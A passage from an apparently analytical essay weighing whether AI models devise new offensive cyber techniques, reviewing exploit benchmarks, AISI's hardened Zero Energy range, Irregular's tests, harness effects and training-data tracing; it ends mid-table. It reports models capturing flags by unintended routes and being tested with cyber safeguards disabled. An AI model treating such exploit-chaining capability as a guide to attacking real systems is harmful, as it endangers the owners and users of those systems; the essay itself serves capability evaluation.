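Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a much larger benchmark, *ExploitGym*, that allows this comparison. It contains 898 known flaws: 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel and the rest in ordinary programs. Each agent starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must run code that the target's security rules should forbid. The V8 and kernel flaws can be tested with or without standard defences.

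In the baseline test, with defences off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview used the intended flaw to succeed on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. With defences on, the models succeeded less often but still completed some tasks. The baseline counts are therefore evidence of skill at building exploits, but only weak evidence that the models devised new techniques.

According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview captured flags on 69 further tasks without using the intended flaw, or 31% of its 226 captures. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share was 21 of 36, or 58%. The designers had not pointed the agents to these other routes, but those routes may already have been documented. The targets are old versions of software, which may contain other flaws that people have since fixed, and an easier way in is often a better-known one. Another model judged whether each success had used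 the intended flaw, and nobody graded the alternatives for originality.

*anamnesis release*, the notes to Heelan's 2026 exploit-generation experiments, describes how Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 adapted to defences added in stages. Both models got past an initial set of defences. Opus consistently used one approach at this stage, while GPT-5.2 also found a second. When a further defence blocked Opus's approach, both models switched to methods that avoided what the new defence protected.

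These models changed their method when the defence changed, which a model replaying one memorised exploit could not have done. Choosing a method to suit the obstacle is a large part of what exploit developers do. But the models got through by using gaps in what each defence covered, and specialists may have known about those gaps for years. In Boden's terms this is exploration, and it is good evidence that the models could adapt but little evidence that they invented a technique.

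### New chains from new flaws

Anthropic's most prominent claim since Mythos Preview concerns five "attack chains" built with an unreleased research model, described in *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (27 October 2026). The chains targeted Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, and their effects ranged from crashing a Windows server to running code on a computer after its user had visited a web page.

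According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), the strongest claim is that one model combined several separate flaws. Anthropic says only a few specialist teams had done this before. The claim is about the model's ability, and it is little evidence that the model used any technique specialists would find new.

The chains are new in a fairly weak sense. Nobody working from public information could already have built a chain that includes an unreported flaw. The chains would be new in a stronger sense if the model had combined the flaws in a way that would surprise a specialist who already knew about all of them. The Chrome chain used four flaws in turn to get past the browser's layers of protection, but those layers largely determine the order in which anyone has to proceed.

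Some of the five may not be chains in the strict sense. The Hacker News lists one CVE each for the Windows and Linux cases, although a CVE record may not describe everything an exploit uses.

The individual flaws are easier to verify. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for particular fixes, and Anthropic says Google had assigned CVEs to 62 flaws that Anthropic reported and fixed them by Chrome 156. Google's notes give credit for only some of these. The public record for the Windows flaw doesn't list who found it, and The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix. The patches are evidence that the flaws were real, but they don't show how the model arrived at an exploit.

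Anthropic made a similar claim in April, when it reported that Mythos Preview had chained four vulnerabilities in one browser exploit. Carlini and colleagues then described the underlying techniques as well understood. The summary of the October work contains no stronger claim about technique, so the five cases should be classed as finding and chaining flaws, not as devising new techniques.

*Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security company XBOW combined three flaws into another Chrome exploit chain between 2 and 7 August 2026. Google paid $250,000 for it, the first full-chain reward under rules introduced in April. The payment is good evidence that the chain worked, because Google is an outside party and was spending its own money, but it doesn't show that any of the techniques were new.

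Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to develop such a chain. XBOW's first submission took two months, and the winning one took six days. These are a vendor's figures, but even if they overstate the speedup several times over, undocumented chains should become much more common. Most will probably follow the established pattern of bypassing successive layers of protection, with different flaws at each layer.

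Dolan-Gavitt says that XBOW split the work into parallel campaigns with narrower goals rather than asking one agent to produce the whole exploit, so people supplied at least part of the plan. Anthropic says that its own model needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". According to The Hacker News, the company does not break down what a person did at each step, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model thought of combining the flaws or followed a plan someone gave it.

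## What does a break-in on a network with no planted route show?

Outsiders can't tell how much of an exploit chain a model planned if people divided up the work for it. In a cyber range, evaluators can avoid this problem by giving the model one goal and leaving it alone. But the range's designers usually plan the attack themselves by planting a route, a sequence of weaknesses from the starting point to the goal that the model has to find and follow.

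*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) reports that the institute first adapted public capture-the-flag tasks, then began building its own networks, called ranges, because the public tasks were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing how defenders monitor a network. A private network also has no write-ups for a model to memorise.

SpecterOps, a security company, designed and built some of these early ranges. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers customers scenarios made to evaluate specific attack paths. A notice with Frank (2026), *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, advertises ranges that check models "against known completion paths".

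A known path lets the designers be sure that the range is solvable and count how many steps each model completes. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps and simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, while an earlier version and GPT-5.5 each completed it in three. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

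Scores on tests with planted weaknesses are weak evidence of invention. Designers can plant only weaknesses they already know how to exploit, so a model can get a perfect score using known techniques. A model may find a different way in, as Mythos Preview did on 69 ExploitGym tasks, but it gets no extra credit for originality.

### A network with no intended way in

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way to compromise it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture.

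Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The corporate, management and research systems are separate. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login credentials for it, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. It received only that objective and had no internet access.

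AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The "five hours" in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long.

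Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it, and doesn't show how long human specialists would have needed. A human baseline on the same network would be far more useful.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the network was not trivial to break into, which makes the successes more informative. AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so the failures don't show that the task was beyond it.

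### Twelve successes on one network

If a model's true success rate on Zero Energy were *p*, the chance of 12 successes in 12 independent runs would be *p*¹², which is below 5% when *p* is below about 0.78. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs therefore put its success rate on this network above about 78%, with 95% confidence (a one-sided bound). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which gives a bound of about 76%. Counting its interrupted run as a failure would lower the bound to 66%, though there is no good reason to count it that way.

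These figures describe repeated attempts on the same network, Zero Energy. Mythos Preview's 12 successes on smart contracts, by contrast, came from 12 different targets, so they were evidence about its chances on a new target. If we treat Zero Energy as one random draw from all networks built to the same standard, one success is compatible with a success rate on such networks as low as 5%.

That bound is much lower than a sensible best guess. Apart from one setup error, nothing suggests that AISI built an unusually weak network, and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record makes it unlikely that the model broke in by luck. But more runs on Zero Energy would not narrow the uncertainty about other networks. For that, AISI would need to build more networks, each of which would take five months.

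It also matters whether the 23 successful runs followed the same route. AISI says that the models identified "attack paths" it had not placed there, and the plural may mean there were several. The variation in running time doesn't show whether the routes differed, since a model can find the same route quickly in one run and slowly in another.

If every run used the same route, the 23 successes are one discovery that two models made repeatedly. That would be strong evidence of reliability, but there would be only one route to check for novelty, and closing a single gap might have stopped every run. If the routes differed, the models depended less on any one gap, but the network also had more holes than its designers thought. The two models come from the same developer and probably share much of their training, so even runs that agree are less independent than they seem.

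OpenAI faced a similar problem when it reduced 1,169 Linux exploits to 948 distinct vulnerabilities. For a range with no planted route, the comparable count would be the number of distinct routes, along with how many runs used each.

### The extra access and the missing defenders

The setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they did not have to break into machines at the edge of the network first. They still had no credentials, but AISI says they effectively started from a position of "assumed compromise", like an intruder who already has a foothold. Zero Energy therefore tested how well the models could take over a network from inside, and gave much less information about whether they could have broken in from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test the two starting points separately.

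The error also shows how little the phrase "no planted route" rules out. The abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that the network's security design had been reviewed and that the network was threat-modelled, meaning its designers had worked out in advance who might attack it and how. But a design review can easily miss a mistake made while building the network. At least one such mistake got through, so there may have been others, and a mistake of this kind can be easy to exploit with well-known methods.

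AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly on simulated machines. A technique that those protections normally block may have worked here, which is a reason for caution about both novelty and realism. The network's software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. If a model exploited a flaw that one of those updates fixes, the flaw was public by the November test, but probably too late for GPT-6 Astra to have learned of it in training.

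No security team was watching the network, and nobody responded to what the models did. Experiments often fail, and failed attempts on a real network can set off alarms, so a model that can try things for 15 hours without consequences has much more freedom to experiment than an intruder who has to stay unnoticed.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. This could make the task harder, because a small network has fewer ways in, or easier, because it takes less time to explore.

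AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the success rates don't apply to the public versions. This hardly matters for the question of novelty, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have found a route. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz reports that AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them.

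### What AISI means by original research

Thesis9 quotes AISI as saying that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". According to Zorz's description of the technical report, this means that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on protocol analysis, the inner workings of operating systems, and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

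This description of how the models worked is good evidence against one kind of recall, in which a model repeats a complete attack it has memorised. Such a model would have had little reason to form hypotheses or run experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which also fits a long search better than the replay of a known solution.

In Boden's terms, however, it is evidence only that the models found things new to them, not things new to the world. Press accounts blur this distinction. Constantin writes that the models did more than reuse known tools, Thesis9 that they did not just apply known techniques, and Zorz that they devised new ones. These claims are progressively stronger, but only Zorz's requires the models to have invented a technique.

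The tools are weak evidence for that last version. If a model repairs an existing tool, a person has probably already written down what the tool does. A tool built from scratch may still carry out a textbook method, and an agent with no internet access has to write whatever it can't find on its machine. The models started with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools, so they evidently needed something those tools didn't do as supplied. That could be a new technique or just an adjustment to an unusual target.

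It is also unclear why this behaviour had not appeared before. The Astra models may have been able to do research that earlier models could not. Another possible explanation is that the earlier ranges had planted routes, and a model that can follow such a route with known techniques has little reason to experiment. AISI could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether GPT-5.6 Sol also formed and tested hypotheses on Zero Energy before it failed.

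### Real products with no planted flaws

A test on many targets avoids Zero Energy's main statistical weakness. FrontierCyber is such a test, run by Irregular, a company that tests the offensive abilities of AI models. Each task gives the model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a security objective whose completion Irregular can verify. Irregular doesn't plant vulnerabilities or define a path in advance.

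Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol 34 (15%). Neither solved any task in the hardest group, called Elite. In the other groups, success changed as follows:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |

The difficulty ratings did not predict the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. Without a planted route, there is no known solution, so nobody can say with confidence how hard one is to find or whether one exists. A failure may mean that the model missed a way in or that the product had none within reach. AISI has the same problem and admits that it can't put a precise number on how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges.

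The tasks with no planted route did separate the two models more clearly than Irregular's suite of smaller, well-defined challenges. On that suite, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which left little room for GPT-6 Astra to do better, though it scored 100% on both.

Some tasks require a previously unknown flaw, but others can be solved by exploiting a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration, so the 86 solved tasks are not 86 new discoveries. GPT-6 Astra did find several zero-days, including one in a widely used open-source database, one in a browser's JavaScript engine and one in an up-to-date mobile device. The first two were memory-corruption flaws, a very familiar class. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the companies and projects responsible. It leaves out the technical details because some of the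 flaws may still be present in products people use, so outsiders can't yet check whether anyone had found them before.

GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run, yet Irregular found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two results are compatible because "hardened" means different things in them. AISI's network followed good defensive practice, but some protections were off and the models had a head start. Irregular also relaxed some targets. For example, it disabled a main layer of protection in the browser task, and it says the exploit would not have fully compromised an ordinary browser by itself. So neither result shows that GPT-6 Astra can defeat a target with every defence in place.

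### Unplanted routes and documented techniques

The strongest conclusion from both tests is that the models had no designer's answer to recall. Because nobody yet knew of a route through Zero Energy, no write-up could have described one, and no file left in the test by mistake could have contained one. The models had to work out how to get from their starting point to the goal on that particular network. This is evidence that they can plan a chain of steps themselves, and AISI says it supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' cyber capability.

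Even on a network with no planned route, a model could pass the test without earning it. The models proved their success on Zero Energy by recovering a secret that belongs to an administrator account, much like in a capture-the-flag task. In principle, a model could have found that secret stored without protection. That is unlikely here, because GPT-5.6 Sol should then have found it too, and the long experiments that AISI describes would have been unnecessary.

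The model could have broken in using only known techniques. The simulated company ran the same kinds of systems as real companies, and people have documented the weaknesses of those systems for many years. SpecterOps, Frank's company, publishes an open-source tool that maps attack paths through corporate networks. A model trained on this material could combine known techniques into a route that nobody had planned. That route would be new only in that it fitted a new network.

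The designers' expertise is some evidence that the models did not rely only on well-known attack paths. The designers specialise in finding such paths, so they would presumably have looked for the well-known ones and closed them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, also said that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. But the designers overlooked the error that gave the models their extra access. The routes may have depended on similar oversights or on something no specialist would have known to look for, and the success rate would be the same in both cases.

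SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre are well placed to tell these apart, because they know which weaknesses they tried to remove. They could go through each distinct route and mark the steps they would have blocked if they had noticed them. Specialists could then search for prior art on the remaining steps.

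## How much of a discovery belongs to the model?

On Zero Energy, AISI gave each model an objective and no further help. Discoveries in real software usually involve more help. Someone has to choose the program, and a person or the harness often chooses the file. The prompt may name a type of flaw or describe an earlier one. After the runs, someone has to separate the real finding from the failures. Any of these steps can supply an idea that people later credit to the model.

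Heelan used almost no harness to find a Linux zero-day with o3, calling the model directly and giving it no tools. But he had been auditing that part of the kernel and had already found flaws there. According to Upwind, a security company, he gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code and asked it to look for one particular type of flaw. So o3 spotted the mistake, but only after Heelan had chosen the program, the code and the kind of mistake to look for.

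Models now make some of these choices themselves. Google's researchers gave Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite as a starting point. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.6, without specialised prompting, looked at past fixes to find similar flaws. Opus thus found for itself much the same hint that the researchers had given Big Sleep.

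Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview little more than a request to find a vulnerability in a program. Their harness assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most promising. People chose the program and designed the procedure, while the model decided where to start.

A person can also make up for what a model lacks. Carlini and colleagues note that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview exploited it unaided. The same result is therefore much stronger evidence of Mythos Preview's ability than of Opus 4.6's. Guidance still helps the newest models. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that companies consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked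 the findings.

### Taking the prompt and context away

Galea Curmi and Wilde found 265 security problems in one production system using 24 pairings of model and harness, and they also measured how much the harness helped. Their harness works in stages. A scanner selects files that match suspicious patterns, about 150 in this case, and an agent investigates them. The agent's model rechecks its own findings, and a model from another developer reviews any that are new. A new finding counts only if a demonstration of it works.

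In the context experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde changed only what the agent saw while investigating. The minimal prompt contained only a request to find vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt contained instructions to think like an attacker, a list of about 27 categories of flaw and guidance on avoiding false alarms. Six further conditions added information about the program to the engineered prompt, such as a map of which functions call which. They ran four models through all eight conditions twice. The table shows the average number of confirmed security problems in three of the conditions, including the version of the map they had chosen in advance as their main test.

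| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Without the engineered prompt and the map, Gemma found about half as many problems and GPT-5.5 found just as many. The middle column suggests that most of the improvement came from the prompt. Adding the map to it helped only Gemma and lowered the other three models' totals, as Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge. The paper's abstract, however, presents the results as showing the value of structured context, which it says helps weaker models more.

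These numbers are noisy. With the map, GLM found 29 problems in one run and 55 in the other. Its runs cost about $71 each with the engineered prompt, compared with $24 with the map and $13 with the minimal prompt, so GLM may have done better with the engineered prompt largely because it worked longer.

GPT-5.5 found 80 problems without a list of flaw types, which is good evidence that it didn't depend on the list for ideas. But the scanner chose the files in every condition, so the experiment can't show how GPT-5.5 would have done if it had chosen them itself. Context can also change which flaws are found, even when the total stays the same. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that maps of function calls shifted the findings away from secrets exposed in logs and towards flaws that depend on how parts of the program connect.

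Of the 265 problems, 227 were found by at least two models, so most of these discoveries did not depend on one particular model. The scanner probably explains part of the overlap, because it sent every model to the same files.

### Repeating the Mythos finds

Provos (2026) makes a much stronger claim for the harness in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, which appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The essay calls vulnerability discovery "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". Provos had built a workflow in which one agent tracks the investigation in a journal and sends specialised agents to study the code and test hypotheses.

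Provos tried an early version on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, one of Anthropic's best-known finds. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code but did not trigger it. Provos then used Opus 4.6 directly and, with some manual steering, got a working demonstration.

Provos knew where to look as well as almost anyone could, having committed the faulty code to OpenBSD himself in 1998, and he pointed the workflow at it. Anthropic had also published an explanation of the flaw, so he could tell when the model was on the right track. He describes no control for this knowledge, such as running the workflow on similar code with no known flaw, or having someone who had not read the explanation steer it.

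He doesn't discuss training data either, but I think it's a small concern here. Anthropic's announcement compares Mythos Preview with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so those two models existed before the explanation was public. If someone repeats the experiment with a newer model, its training data may include the explanation.

The repetition therefore shows that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise the flaw in code that someone had selected, but not that the workflow would have found it in OpenBSD as a whole.

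Provos's new finds are better evidence. With Opus 4.6, the workflow found an unreported flaw in a widely used media framework. With GLM 5.1, whose weights are public, it found an 18-year-old flaw in a software library. No published explanation could have helped with these. Outsiders can't check them yet, though, because Provos is withholding the names while the maintainers fix the flaws. He says the later investigations ran without manual steering, but that fully validating the media flaw took some human guidance.

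This supports the claim that discovery did not require Mythos Preview. It doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model, because Provos reports no comparison without the workflow. A smaller model he tried could not run the workflow, and he concedes that model quality still matters.

Others who tried to repeat the finds gave the models different amounts of help. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight small or inexpensive models only the flawed FreeBSD function, with some explanation of its role. All eight found the flaw. After a reader objected, Fort ran six of them three times each on the repaired function, and they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. A warning was therefore only 1.5 times as likely on the flawed code as on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

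Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test that gave the model less information. The researchers chose the file, and the model divided it into sections and examined each one. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time, but neither fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg, a video program, or wolfSSL, an encryption library.

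Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that none of five models found either of two Mythos flaws when asked to examine the whole file. They succeeded only with "extremely revealing hints". This doesn't necessarily contradict Vidoc's result, since Vidoc's models also failed on some flaws. Dividing a file into sections may have helped too, and a harness can do that without any information about the flaws.

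Fort argues that a well-designed harness would give a model the same narrow view of the code as his test did. It would, but it would also do so for thousands of sound functions, and a model that flagged two-thirds of them would be useless for discovery. A model may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary sound code than on a function that was recently flawed, but Fort's test didn't measure this. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort calls these "toy experiments" and points instead to the zero-days found by his company, AISLE. Those finds are better evidence for his position, because nobody had told AISLE's system where the flaws were.

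### Changing the harness or the model

In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley varied the harness and the model separately. GPT-5.5 got one step further on one flaw with OpenAI's Codex harness than with the standard harness, reaching the point where it could run its own code. Mythos Preview reached that step on 18 flaws with the standard harness.

The harness mattered more at the earlier steps. Lee and Brumley also tested automatic coaching, which urged a model to continue if it stopped early and to submit its work if it had gone fifty turns without doing so. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained limited powers inside the browser engine on 22 flaws instead of 13. The messages contained no ideas about the flaws, so GPT-5.5 apparently had the ability to get that far but, without coaching, often stopped too early or failed to submit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8 with coaching, partly because connection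 failures ended more of its runs early.

This is strong evidence that Mythos Preview's advantage in building exploits came mainly from the model. But Lee and Brumley tried only one company's harness, with one model, and Codex is a general coding tool. A harness built by browser specialists might help more. Every model also started with the flaw and its patch, so the comparison doesn't measure how well models find flaws.

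The evidence on discovery is less clear. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports a big gap between models used alone and custom harnesses in finding one type of access-control flaw. Semgrep makes one of those harnesses, so it has an interest in the result.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review, concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development but that its advantage in discovery is uncertain. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic's programme giving defenders access to the model included up to $100 million in credits, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer program that its maintainers had reportedly already checked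 with several AI tools. Either those tools had found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find, or curl had few flaws left.

### Many attempts and one winner

More spending buys more attempts, and enough attempts can make a weak model look capable. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In one of Heelan's tests, o3 found a known flaw in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, 36 runs give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. A model that succeeds once in a thousand runs would need about 3,000 for the same chance. Given enough money, both models would find the flaw, and a headline reporting only the discovery would not show how many runs each needed.

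Someone also has to recognise the successful run. Heelan, who already knew the answer, counted 28 false reports alongside the eight correct ones. A person who didn't know it would have had to reject three or four false reports for every real one, and would have supplied much of the judgement. Software can do this checking for memory errors. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects them, and all 112 flaws they reported to Firefox from Opus 4.6's work were real. They had no comparable tool for flaws in a program's logic.

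Automated testing tools that feed programs random input have found thousands of previously unknown flaws, but nobody concludes that the tools conceived of them. A language model reads the code and forms hypotheses, so its attempts aren't random in the same way. Still, if it needs thousands of attempts to find a flaw, the discovery is weaker evidence that it can work out such a flaw by reasoning.

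Cost per find doesn't measure how much of a discovery belongs to the model. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, so each find cost a few hundred dollars. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that figure makes sense only in hindsight. Most of the $20,000 was probably spent because nobody knew in advance where to look. The harness also pointed the agents at different files, so one success in a thousand runs isn't the model's success rate on that flaw. Estimating that rate would require repeated runs on the right file, as in Vidoc's test, where Opus 4.6 succeeded three times out of three.

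In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Mythos Preview had similar costs per fully exploited flaw but very different success rates. GPT-5.5 cost about $10 a run, so its 123 runs came to about $1,230, and only one produced a complete exploit. Mythos Preview's 123 runs cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,390 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited, and it typically succeeded in two runs out of three on each of those flaws.

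Anthropic's own tests show a similar difference in success per attempt. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In another test, each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten targets, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 gained full control of none, a difference that extra attempts can't explain.

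Selection can also affect which successes readers hear about. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities, and it chose 40 as potentially exploitable. It wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40, and the researchers picked two to describe in detail. Those two exploits show the model at its best, but the success rate across all 40 better predicts how it will do on the next flaw it selects.

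## Can an output be traced back to the training data?

Documents in a model's training data supply part of many discoveries, as do people and harnesses. Researchers have four main ways to look for the training data's contribution. They can search the data for the output, test whether the model shows signs of having been trained on a particular text, estimate how much one document affected the output, or change the data and check whether a model trained on it can still do the task. Only the last method comes close to showing whether a model could have produced something absent from its training data, and it is also the most expensive.

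### Searching for the same words

Searching for an output's source requires the complete training data, which few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI publishes it for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's answers with all of it. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

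Reading through that much text for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index built with infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections. Infini-gram treats every position in the data as the start of a passage and sorts these passages alphabetically. Passages that begin with the same words are then next to each other, so the program can find a phrase much as a person finds a name in a telephone directory. For each position in the model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest stretch starting there that appears verbatim in the data. It then keeps the stretches that are long or contain uncommon words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of average length took about 4.5 seconds.

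A match is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the tool found one line of its calculation word for word in the training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten. Many problems need that calculation, so the match doesn't show that the model had seen this problem or that it needed the matching document to do the calculation. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output.

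A failed search is weak evidence too, because changing a few words can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below a rival method on a measure of how high it ranked the true source. Each new name breaks up the matching text, leaving short fragments that many other documents also contain.

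Unusual wording does not imply an unusual idea. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 judgements by expert writers on passages written by people and by models. They ranked expressions by how rarely the same sequences of words appear in a large body of text, and the writers considered about 91% of the rarest quarter not creative. Rarer expressions were somewhat more likely to be judged creative, but rarity alone is a poor test. I expect it to be even worse for code, where a programmer can make any textbook routine look unique by choosing odd names.

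### Searching for the same idea

Looser searches catch some of what an exact search misses. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings. This lets it find phrases even when words have been replaced, added or left out. For example, it gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62. It usually searches 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 0.3 seconds, and it found test questions in training text that exact searches missed. But it matches words in order, so it would probably miss an explanation that presents the same steps in a different order, or a program that carries out what the original only described.

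Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for matches in content rather than wording. They sampled the training data for Olmo 3, a later open model, and turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question in two programming benchmarks, they took passages from the most similar 0.1% and asked another model whether learning to solve the task in the passage would be enough to solve the question.

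Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate in the data. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Spiesberger and colleagues then ran the duplicates through the filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data. The best filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

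The paper calls its prevalence figures lower bounds because the judging model missed some duplicates, but false alarms inflate the figures. With 100 candidate passages per problem, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give 63% of problems at least one spurious duplicate. A second, stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many false alarms, but I trust the finding that filters miss most duplicates more than the exact percentages.

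*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents open models, acknowledges the same weakness. The developers looked for any sequence of eight tokens shared between a test question and the training data, removed the matching documents, and reported that contamination was rare. They add that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. Their result therefore applies only to copied questions.

Searching by meaning also takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data (used late in training to teach the model to follow instructions and solve tasks), but only a 1% sample of the much larger body of text the model is trained on first. A sample that small is enough to estimate how common duplicates are. It is nearly useless for showing that an exploit technique is absent, because if ten documents in the full data describe the technique, a 1% sample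 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them.

### Testing whether a model knows a text

A membership test judges whether a text was in a model's training data, without requiring access to that data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the tester can supply a text and check the probabilities of its tokens. Training on a text tends to raise these probabilities, so a text from the training data should contain fewer low-probability tokens than a new one.

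Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, turned this into a simple score called Min-K% probability. For a text *x* with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, the tester finds the *k*% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

The sum covers only the selected tokens, and *E* is the number of them. A score closer to zero means that even the text's least predictable words didn't surprise the model much. Shi and colleagues use *k* = 20, so for a text of ten tokens the score depends on the two least likely. Here are three such texts with invented probabilities:

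| Text | Two lowest probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
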